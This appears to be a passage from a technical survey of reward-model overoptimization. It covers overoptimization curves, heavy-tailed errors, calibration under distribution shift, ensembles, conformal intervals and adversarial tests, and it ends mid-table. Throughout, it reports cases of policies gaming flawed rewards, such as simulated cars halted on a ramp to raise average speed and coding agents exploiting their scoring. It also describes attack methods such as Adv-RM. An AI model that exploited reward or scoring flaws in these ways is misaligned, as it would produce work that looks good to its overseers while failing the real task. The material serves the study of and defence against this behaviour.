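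The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. It also reweighted the same responses to imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This peak score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in every setting, including some with a third of the labels randomly flipped.

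The evidence for strongly diminishing returns is good, since a straight line in $M$ explained less than 60% of the variation in the settings with the smallest proxy. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because plain $\ln M$ fit about as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peaks, so they didn't directly test whether the best KL budget follows their rule. They also say that human preferences and actual policy training remain to be tested.

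The theory also assumes that one response's reward gives no information about another's, whereas the experiment tested the proxies on new prompts, where they could succeed only by generalizing. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, going from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The gains may therefore come more from the variety of prompts than from the number of comparisons, and a developer who collected ten times as many comparisons on the same prompts might gain even less.

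The limit doesn't apply to ratings that developers collect as the policy improves, because the theorem assumes they choose all the pairs in advance. Gao and colleagues use their reinforcement learning formula to estimate how much these later ratings help. If developers divide a run into $k$ equal stages and retrain the proxy at each one, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \ln k$. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, a single stage peaks at a gold score of 1.36, and dividing the same distance into two stages would give 2.30. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage. That assumption can't hold for large $k$, because the gold score would then rise without limit as the stages got shorter.

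### What a curve reveals about coverage

Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always lower the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks outputs perfectly, so best-of-n works as well as it would with the true reward. The paper also summarizes work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

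Random noise doesn't explain a decline either, at least in the simplest case. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the real share of any gain in the proxy score is the variance of the true reward divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The gold score therefore keeps rising, though more slowly than the proxy score.

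The gold score can fall below its starting value only if the proxy overrates outputs that are worse than average. If the proxy's errors were independent of true quality, favoring higher scores could never make the average output worse, however the errors were distributed. Gao and colleagues think the declines they saw came mainly from the policy leaving the range of the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to reward length, and a policy will then write answers far longer than anyone wants.

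An early peak therefore suggests that the ratings thinly cover the outcomes this optimizer reaches. *APLOT* (2025) trained several proxies on 40,000 comparisons and tested them with best-of-n on prompts from outside the training distribution, using a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. For one of the two policies, the gold scores of several proxies leveled off or fell beyond 2 nats, or only about 19 candidates. The paper promotes its own training method, whose curve kept rising, so its choice of competing methods deserves some caution.

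The curve doesn't show where the gap is, because a proxy that overrates long answers could have the same curve as one that overrates grid plans without a reserve. To tell them apart, someone has to read the outputs from around the peak, or sort them into groups and draw a curve for each. The density ratios from the previous section can help choose the groups, because the gap is likely to be in a group that has become much more common while its gold score has fallen.

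The smooth average curve also hides how much the gold score can jump around on a single question. Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, it chose "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it chose one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold judge therefore scored the pothole above the sponge, the correct answer, so its scores were flawed too.

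A rare disaster can have almost no effect on the average gold score. Suppose optimization improves 999 grid plans in 1,000 by one standard deviation of the gold score, and the remaining plan blacks out a city. The gold judge was trained on ordinary preferences, so it may score the blackout only 5 standard deviations below average, even though the harm is thousands of times greater than that of a wasteful plan. The average gold score still rises by about 0.99. If the engineers score 500 plans for each point on the curve, a given point has a 61% chance of including no blackouts. Plotting the worst 1% of gold scores along with the average would help reveal disasters that are common enough to appear in the sample.

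### Heavy-tailed errors

Extrapolating a curve assumes that the errors a policy will find later resemble those it has already found. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this assumption can fail badly if a proxy's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. It proves that when the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy reaches an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

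Suppose the chance of a proxy score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Scores above a million then have probability $10^{-18}$. A new policy that produces them once in 100,000 tries, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy score by more than 10. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.0003 nats, because it makes these scores about $10^{13}$ times more likely, the natural logarithm of which is about 30, and that is multiplied by the one-in-100,000 chance of producing them. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of $e^{-t}$, raising the average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 7.6 nats.

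This policy would be almost exactly at the starting point of an overoptimization curve. Its average true reward would also have barely changed, unless its rare outputs were extremely good or bad. The average density ratio, which is about 100 million, would show that the policy had changed.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty leads to ever better outcomes. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for adversarial text and found none that would produce a large gain at low divergence. Using the best text from that search in 1% of outputs would add 13 nats of divergence and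 raise the average score by less than 0.03.

These tests can't rule out rarer errors. The main sample contained 16,000 responses, so it would probably miss errors much rarer than one in 16,000, and the adversarial search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed, so it is puzzling that Gao and colleagues saw the gold score decline. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those experiments depended on true quality. In their example, a proxy is right on average at every level of quality and makes errors only on mediocre outputs. Strong optimization then selects mediocre outputs, because the proxy can greatly overrate only those. A developer who checks only that errors are small and balanced would miss this problem.

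Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure but can leave a system with no incentive to keep a bad outcome from getting worse. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading system, whose capped reward might penalize a huge loss no more than a moderate one. A grid operator's reward could likewise treat a week-long blackout as no worse than an hour-long one.

### Abrupt changes with capability

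The other threat to extrapolation is that a more capable policy may do something entirely different. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They wrote the rewards by hand, so rating errors played no part. They varied the policy's network size and, in some cases, its training time, the precision of its actions or the quality of its observations.

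In one traffic simulation, the policy controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true goal was to keep journeys short, but the reward measured the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge smoothly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge, which let the many cars already on the highway drive faster. This increased the reward but sharply reduced the true value.

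Optimization lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases, and in four of them the drop was abrupt. The flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so measuring the correlation beforehand wouldn't have given much warning. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends isn't enough to ensure safety. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each detector did poorly on at least one task, where it had less than a 60% chance of ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

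It isn't clear that more capable policies generally exploit rewards more. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models overoptimized less, but in DPO and its relatives the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger network improves both. Pan and colleagues kept the reward fixed, which is closer to what happens when a developer upgrades a policy but reuses an old reward model. A good curve from a small policy isn't enough to show that a large one is safe, though their result doesn't mean that such an upgrade will usually go wrong.

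### Curves without a gold judge

In real use, the reward model is often the best judge developers have, apart from people. The gold models that serve as judges in experiments are also imperfect. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), the gold model agreed with human choices on 75.2% of validation comparisons. Some of the disagreement probably reflects differences between raters, but a curve based on such a judge can't show errors that the judge shares with the proxy. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about their own setup and add that it leaves out any mismatch between people's labels and what people want.

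Lambert describes a stand-in that splits the comparisons in half, trains one reward model on each half, and optimizes against the first while using the second to score the results. This can expose errors due to chance in a particular sample, but not a gap that both halves share. If the grid engineers split their 10,000 scenarios, each half would contain about five from region B, both models would learn that cheaper is better, and both scores would keep rising until the blackout.

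Asking people works better if they can judge the outcomes, but it's expensive. Suppose people prefer the policy's output to a reference 60% of the time at one point on the curve and 58% at the next. A difference of that size needs about 4,600 judgments at each point to be statistically significant. A curve with ten points would need 46,000, which is more than many developers collect to train the reward model. Having people judge only a few widely spaced points is cheaper and can reveal a large decline, but it won't locate the peak precisely.

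Some direct evidence indicates that the decline also appears when people judge the output. Pan and colleagues cite *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in which human judges found that summaries got worse when a policy optimized the learned reward too far.

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) instead uses repeated human ratings to predict the curve before any optimization. It covers only small amounts of optimization, where the mathematics is simple. If a policy shifts slightly towards outputs with higher proxy scores, the true reward rises by about $\rho\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward among the starting policy's outputs. People can estimate ρ by rating ordinary outputs. But an outcome that makes up one in a thousand of those outputs has little effect on ρ unless its true reward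 is extreme, so the prediction gives almost no warning of what happens when the policy reaches region B.

*SpecBench* (2026) provides early evidence on long-running agents. It measures how severely coding agents exploit the way their work is scored, and plots this against program size instead of KL divergence. Average and 90th-percentile severity both grew with program size, though size explained only a modest part of the variation. Less capable models exploited the scoring more, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues usually found. *SpecBench* suggests that large programs offer more opportunities for exploitation because they have more parts that must work together. If that's right, a curve measured on short tasks will be too optimistic for long ones, even with the same policy and reward model.

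## Calibration of reward models away from their training data

Plotting an overoptimization curve requires a trustworthy judge at every point. Developers could use far fewer judgments if a reward model's confidence fell whenever its scores became unreliable. Whether it does depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

### Expected calibration error

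A reward model's confidence in a comparison is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the outcome it scores higher, so this confidence runs from 50% to 100%. A calibrated model picks the outcome people prefer in 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level.

Nobody can check this on a single pair. Researchers therefore sort $n$ test pairs into $M$ bins by confidence, usually ten, and calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE:

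$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of pairs in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that the model ranks correctly, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the model's average confidence on them.

Suppose the grid engineers' reward model is 100% confident and always right in region A, but 95% confident and always wrong in region B. On the rated set, where one scenario in a thousand is in B, its ECE is 0.001 × 0.95, or about 0.001. On the optimized policy's plans, half of which are in B, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.48. An ECE therefore means little without the distribution it was measured on, and measuring it on the policy's plans requires new ratings of those plans. A hundred would be plenty here, because they would show that the model's accuracy is 50%, give or take 10 percentage points.

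Even on the right distribution, a low ECE can hide a dangerous region, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel. If a tenth of the plans were in B, and the model were wrong about all of those and right about the rest, it would have an ECE of zero as long as it was 90% confident about every plan.

Developers can also improve calibration by rescaling a reward model's scores, without improving its choices. Doubling every score raises the confidence for a 1.5-point gap from 82% to 95%, but best-of-n still picks the same outputs. *WildReward* (2026) fits two scaling parameters on half of a benchmark and reports an ECE of 2.76% on the other half. Both halves come from the same distribution, so the figure doesn't measure how well calibrated the scores would remain after optimization.

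Reinforcement learning uses the size of a reward model's scores as well as their order. *SWE-RM* (2025), which trains reward models for coding agents, treats each score as the probability that an attempt succeeds. If the reward model is overconfident at some score, the next update reinforces every attempt with that score too strongly.

Engineers using best-of-n can check for reward model errors before they optimize. Best-of-n selects by score alone, so for a given request, its picks at any score level are a random sample of the starting policy's outputs at that level. If the rated plans came from the starting policy, engineers can use the reward model's accuracy on the highest-scoring ones to estimate its accuracy after selection. In the grid example, the ten top-scoring plans are all in region B, and the reward model is wrong about all ten.

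### Translated summaries and random words

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) published an early study of reward models under distribution shift, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They tested an open reward model on people's comparisons of summaries, where the prompt is the text to summarize and the responses are two summaries. To create a shift, they machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both from English into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

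| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses did most of the damage. Translating only the prompts cost two points of accuracy and slightly improved calibration.

To control the size of the shift more finely, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced words at random with a chosen probability. As they corrupted more of the words in the responses, accuracy fell before confidence did, which left the model overconfident. With heavy corruption, confidence dropped too, and calibration became better than on the original summaries. The translations had a similar effect to a corruption rate of about 15%, which is in the overconfident range.

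The good calibration on heavily corrupted text isn't very reassuring. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that the original preferences may no longer apply to such text, and when both summaries are nonsense, a confidence near 50% is about right. An optimizer, by contrast, selects outputs that score far above the alternatives. Any output that scores 3 points above a reference gets a confidence of 95%, however bad it is.

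The same problem affects the detector that LeVine and colleagues propose for unfamiliar inputs. It computes an "energy" from the two scores,

$$-\ln(e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}),$$

and treats high energy as a sign of unfamiliarity. For translated responses, its AUROC was 73%, meaning that a random shifted pair had a higher energy than a random ordinary pair 73% of the time. But energy falls as scores rise, so a policy that finds overrated outputs will make them look more familiar to this detector.

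### Calibration in newer models

Newer networks may stay better calibrated under distribution shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that older image classifiers became extremely overconfident as images grew less like the training data, while current ones moved only slightly towards overconfidence. But image classifiers aren't reward models, and nobody had optimized those images to get a high score.

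Recent reward models are fairly well calibrated on benchmarks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on RewardBench, a standard test set, from 26.7% for its baseline to 5.2%. *RewardUQ* (2026) trained several kinds of reward model on one preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench, where their ECE stayed below 10%. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) reports that models that are well calibrated on RewardBench 2 also tend to be accurate, but not reliably enough for one measure to replace the other.

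Results are worse for process reward models, which estimate, partway through a solution, how likely it is to end in a correct answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that these models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially when a weak language model was solving the problem. Fine-tuning for calibration removed most of the bias. Several other calibration methods did poorly on competition mathematics problems from outside the training distribution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) found that errors were centered on zero for one mathematics dataset but substantially larger for another.

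Developers can therefore calibrate reward models well on familiar benchmarks, and can sometimes correct the calibration for a known distribution shift. There is much less evidence about outputs that an optimizer has selected for their high scores. *RewardUQ*, the broadest of these comparisons, deliberately excludes reinforcement learning.

### Ensembles

Calibration describes many predictions together, but to flag one particular outcome, developers need to estimate how uncertain its score is. They usually do this by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree.

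Suppose five reward models score a grid plan at 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and 0.2, and all five score a second plan at 1.5. The averages are 1.64 and 1.5, so an optimizer that uses the average picks the first plan, even though the models disagree about it. Taking the lowest score instead gives 0.2 and 1.5, and subtracting half the variance from the average gives about 1.4 and 1.5. Both cautious rules rank the second plan higher.

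*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested these rules with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. The five proxies shared a pretrained base and training data and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, while plain averaging did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty stopped it. Stopping it with a single reward model took a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

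Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. Fine-tuning each one five times gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were nearly equally accurate on held-out data. But when one reward model picked the best of $n$ outputs, reward models with the same pretrained base also overrated its picks, while those with a different base scored them significantly lower.

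Fine-tuning makes fairly small changes to the features that a network learned in pretraining. If a base network represents long summaries and good summaries in much the same way, five models fine-tuned from it are all likely to confuse the two, whatever their random seeds. Changing the seed mostly changes how each model weighs the features, and it can't add a distinction that the base network lacks.

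Ensembles with different bases did better. In best-of-n on the summarization task, their picks beat the starting policy's outputs 90% of the time, compared with 87% for ensembles that shared a base and 85% for single models. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences scored these comparisons, so it may have shared some of the errors.

Even in the diverse ensembles, the members had failures in common. In one experiment, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data, but roughly half of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning against the ensemble. In another task, summaries doubled in length. In a third, where the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with few numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these patterns. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree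 about close calls, whereas the policy moves far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same direction.

The two studies differ in several ways, including the source of the labels and how long the policies trained. Coste and colleagues' synthetic labels contained random mistakes, which averaging and comparing models should handle best. A gap in the ratings that all the models share is harder to handle, as it was when two reward models each trained on half of the comparisons.

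Ensembles that use less memory don't help with this. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with several final layers, and reports that this limits overoptimization as well as a full ensemble does. But because the members share a network, they have even more in common than those of a full ensemble.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach measures how far an outcome is from the rated ones in the reward model's own embedding, the list of numbers that its last layer weights and adds up to get a score. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, define the uncertainty of an outcome with embedding $e$ as

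$$U=b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1}e},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over all the rated responses, λ is a small constant and $b$ sets the scale. Apart from the square root and the scale, this is the leverage score from the section on density ratios, and it is cheap to compute because $M$ stays fixed. The proof that $U$ limits the error, up to a constant, assumes an infinitely wide network.

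Bayesian methods give a similar formula. They start with a spread of plausible weights for the last layer, narrow it using the ratings, and compute how much the score varies over the weights that remain. *RewardUQ* tests a version in which $M$ sums over the differences between the two embeddings in each pair.

As with leverage scores, the version with differences is the better guide to coverage. Suppose that in 10,000 comparisons, the safety thresholds are loose in both plans of half the pairs and intact in both plans of the rest. One feature equals 1 when the thresholds are loose and 0 otherwise, and λ and $b$ are both 1. If we ignore the other features, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives this feature an uncertainty of about 0.01, while the version with differences gives 1.

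*RewardUQ* compared four methods, including ensembles and a Bayesian last layer, and found none that was best overall. Model size and the choice of starting network mattered more than the method. Methods that keep the network fixed did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model.

### Does uncertainty find the errors?

An uncertainty estimate is useful for judging coverage only if, among the outcomes an optimizer visits, it is highest where the reward model is most wrong. Developers can test this by sampling outputs from the optimized policy, getting fresh judgments of them, and computing the rank correlation between uncertainty and error. A correlation of 1 would mean that sorting by uncertainty also sorts by error, and 0 would mean that higher uncertainty doesn't tend to go with higher error. They should look separately at outputs with high scores and low uncertainty,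 since a policy penalized for uncertainty will move toward them. If they add such a penalty, they need to repeat the test on the new policy.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that an ensemble's disagreement tracks its error. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained a model on a full set of human comparisons and used it as an oracle, so they knew the exact probability of every label. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from the oracle. The ensemble's predictions had been well calibrated in their experiments on human labels, but the rank correlation between its disagreement and its error, measured against the oracle, was at most 0.36 with 42 members and about 0.25 with three. Using the ensemble's disagreement to choose which pairs to label also worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving attributed this to the members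 sharing a pretrained base, an explanation that Eisenstein and colleagues' results later supported.

Their test summaries came from existing datasets. Zhang and colleagues saved samples every ten steps of a PPO run, which is closer to the test that matters. They used a 13-billion-parameter gold judge and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, and their uncertainty measure rose as the gap between proxy and gold rewards grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, about the same total size as the proxy, tracked the gap less well, and on one of the two datasets its disagreement didn't rise steadily with the gap. Using five models instead of three didn't fix this.

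This is encouraging, but both the gap and the distance from the training data tend to grow as a run goes on, so a measure could follow that trend and still fail to pick out the bad outputs at any one step. Zhang and colleagues also used their measure in training, with human preference data and people helping to judge the results. The simplest version, which penalizes each output for its own uncertainty, improved average quality over ordinary PPO. It won 50% of comparisons and lost 30% on summarization, and won 33.5% and lost 27% on dialogue.

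*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) ranks predictions on three preference datasets by uncertainty and measures the error on the most confident half. Most existing uncertainty methods selected predictions with lower error than a random selection, but none did so consistently across datasets and metrics. The paper's own method performed best, but the test used data that no optimizer had shifted.

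### Intervals with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses past errors to build an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability, without assumptions about the model. Suppose the engineers collect 10,000 new plans from the same source as the rated set, and operators score each one. The reward model is exactly right in region A and 3 points off in region B. For a 95% interval, the engineers find the smallest margin that covers 95% of the errors. More than 99% of the errors are zero, so the margin is zero. This works for new plans from the same source, but the interval misses the true score for the half of the optimized policy's plans that fall in region B.

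*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) corrects for this by multiplying each error's weight by its density ratio. Region B plans have a ratio of 500 and region A plans about 0.5, so the ten B plans together count as much as the 9,990 A plans. The margin becomes 3, and every plan's interval contains the true value.

The method also gives weight to the new plan, whose error could be anything. For a plan in region B, this weight is 500 out of a total of 10,500, or 4.8%. The ten relevant ratings are therefore just enough for a 95% interval, but a 99% interval would have to be infinitely wide. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting reduces the effective sample size and makes the results less dependable.

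The guarantee depends on accurate ratios. If the engineers estimated the ratio for region B at 20 instead of 500, the margin would fall back to zero and the interval would again fail half the time. If no rated plan were in B, the true ratio would be infinite and no weighting could help. The guarantee also holds only on average across the policy's plans, so a 95% interval can fail every time in a region that contains 5% of them.

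The target distribution must not depend on the ratings used to compute the interval. This condition is easy to break with a reward model, because an optimized policy depends on the ratings that trained its reward model. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) describes methods for handling this "feedback covariate shift". A simpler solution is to compute the interval from ratings that played no part in training or optimization, and to collect new ones if the engineers change the policy after seeing the result.

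The true value of a given outcome must also stay the same. It may change for process reward models, because the chance of success from a half-finished solution depends on which policy finishes it. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* separates this effect from the reward model's own error. Similarly, a grid plan with a small reserve could be safe with an experienced operator but unsafe with a new controller. A density ratio over plans would not correct for that difference.

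### Uncertainty that more ratings would remove

A reward model may give a plan a 60% chance of being preferred because its training data included too few similar plans, or because 40% of people prefer the alternative. More ratings would resolve the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but would only confirm the second, called aleatoric.

An ensemble of reward models can separate a real split in human preferences from the models' uncertainty about what people prefer. If every member gives a probability of 60%, the ensemble predicts a real 60/40 split. If half the members give 95% and half give 25%, the average is still 60%, but the members disagree about the probability. The total variance of a yes-or-no choice at 60% is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Disagreement between members accounts for none of this variance in the first ensemble and about 0.12 in the second, where the rest comes from the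 uncertainty in each member's prediction.

Engineers who mix up the two may spend their rating budget on questions that divide people and learn little about region B. Gleave and Irving suspect this is why labeling the pairs with the least confident predictions didn't help in their experiments.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) allows for differences between raters and puts confidence intervals around differences in reward. For one pair of answers, the interval runs from −1.14 to 1.18, which under Bradley–Terry corresponds to a preference probability between 24% and 77%, so the ratings don't show which answer is better. For another pair, the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71, or 59% to 94%, so the ratings clearly favor one answer.

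Some errors fit neither category. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that if no reward model in the class matches people's preferences exactly, even unlimited ratings yield only the best approximation on the distribution the ratings came from. That approximation may be poor on the outputs the policy shifts to during training. With enough data, every member of an ensemble could converge on it, so their disagreement would no longer reveal the error.

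### Confidence from a missing feature

In the hardest case, the reward model is trained on ten million comparisons of grid plans, all of which leave the safety thresholds intact. Suppose a policy then proposes a cheap plan with ample reserve but loosened thresholds. The reward model assigns a 95% probability that people would prefer it to the standard plan, as it would for any other cheap plan with ample reserve.

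An ensemble would flag the plan only if its members weighted the thresholds differently. If they all started from a network that gave the thresholds almost no weight, no rating would have changed that, and they would agree. A distance measure works only if loosening the thresholds changes the embedding. Training didn't reward preserving that information, and if the network has discarded it, the plan's embedding will be very close to those of thousands of rated plans. A classifier that uses the same embedding would then estimate a density ratio close to 1, so the conformal interval would be narrow too.

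Only a comparison that involves loosened thresholds could expose the error, and the rater would have to notice that they are loose.

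## Adversarial tests on scenarios kept out of training

An adversarial test searches for comparisons that expose a reward model's errors, rather than relying on a random sample to contain one. A search program proposes outcomes and keeps those that the reward model scores highly. An independent judge then rates them without seeing the scores. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), Bukharin, Qian and colleagues count an attack as successful when the reward model scores one response above another and the judge reverses the ranking. Two similar responses can meet this condition by chance, so the researchers add a stricter one when the judge is a gold reward model. The adversarial response must then score above the starting policy's average on the target reward model and about two standard deviations below average on the gold model.

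A low rating might also just mean that the judge found an outcome strange. *RubricArmor* (2026), which looks for flaws in lists of grading criteria, addresses this by requiring the attacker to name a specific defect. The attack counts only if the response earns full marks and a separate judge confirms that the defect is real and makes the response substantially worse. In the grid example, an operator would have to confirm, for instance, that a high-scoring plan loosens the safety thresholds and that this could cause a blackout.

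The engineers can learn about coverage from such a test only if they keep its scenarios out of training. A random tenth of the rated scenarios would have the same gaps as the rest, so the engineers should hold back whole categories, such as every scenario with a storm or a software update. They should also hold back a search method, because a reward model repaired using one search method will tend to do well against that method in particular.

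### Constructing hypothetical behavior

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed an early search of this kind for systems that act over many steps. Their method, ReQueST, constructs trajectories that no system has carried out and asks a user to label them. It starts by training a generative model on recorded behavior, which estimates the probability $p(\tau)$ of a trajectory $\tau$. It then looks for the trajectory that maximizes

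$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau),$$

where $J$ sets the goal of the search and $\lambda$ sets how realistic the result has to be.

The researchers used four goals. Maximizing the predicted reward finds behavior that the reward model may overrate, and minimizing it finds examples of unsafe behavior. Maximizing disagreement within an ensemble of reward models finds cases where a label would probably change the predictions. Maximizing distance from labeled trajectories finds unfamiliar ones.

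Distance may be the most useful of these when every member of an ensemble ignores a feature, such as the grid's safety thresholds. Reddy and colleagues measure it with a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct states. That network may keep information that the reward model discards.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training, and in the opposite corner, closer to the trap, in the final test. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels. Two baseline methods used labels only for what an agent did in the training environment, where it rarely went near the trap. Their reward models detected none of the unsafe states, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. The reward model trained with ReQueST detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered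 one.

The navigation search worked only with $\lambda = 0$, which let it place the agent anywhere on the map, including places the agent could not have reached. In a car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues got the best results by allowing only feasible trajectories. They point out that people may find unrealistic trajectories hard to interpret and label, a problem that didn't arise in these experiments because a program did the labeling.

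A search can also find only what its generator can produce. In an experiment on handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST could construct the missing digits because its generative model had been trained on all ten. If the engineers' simulator treats the safety thresholds as constants, the search will not find a plan that loosens them under any choice of $J$.

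*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later applied ReQueST to a 3D environment with real human feedback. It reports about a tenth as many instances of unsafe behavior as reinforcement learning typically requires. This result assumes that people can recognize unsafe or nearly unsafe states. Both papers used the labels for training, so a developer who wanted to use ReQueST as a test would have to keep them out.

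### Scoring every one-token answer

When the set of possible outcomes is small enough, developers can test every one. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten open reward models, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma. Its independent data on human preferences came from a website where volunteers judge people, concepts and things that have Wikipedia pages.

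Even reward models from the same developer ranked the tokens very differently. The models tended to overrate common tokens, and they gave low scores to references to groups including Black people, Jews and gay people. One model scored "pathologist" and "blacks" almost exactly as low as "killers".

Christian and colleagues suggest that these low scores may be a side effect of training reward models to avoid harm. That would be a coverage problem. If a group's name appeared mostly in hostile text that raters rejected, few comparisons would have distinguished the name from the hostility. Test pairs from the same source wouldn't distinguish them either, but scoring the name by itself does.

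A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows 16 billion two-token answers, so the researchers used a guided search for longer sequences, which can miss some of them. Scoring every option is still practical for some systems that take actions. A control panel with 20 switches has about a million settings, so engineers could score all of them and have operators check the few hundred with the highest scores.

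### Training a policy to attack

For longer outputs, developers can use reinforcement learning as the search. Adv-RM, the method that Bukharin and colleagues propose, trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. If $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's, the attacker earns

$$R_1 - \lambda R_2$$

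for any response that the target scores above the starting policy's average, and less for any other. They tried values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model counts for much more than an extra-high score from the target. After training, they keep only the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.

In a synthetic setting with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, all attacks on test prompts met the strict condition for success. By comparison, a policy trained against the same reward model for three times the optimal duration met the condition in only 1.3% of its responses, mostly because it still wrote good responses with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

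They then attacked three leading reward models. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method and target, without knowing which method had produced which response. Language models judged a separate set. The table gives the share of attacks that each judge confirmed.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Overlong training, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
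| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 20% |
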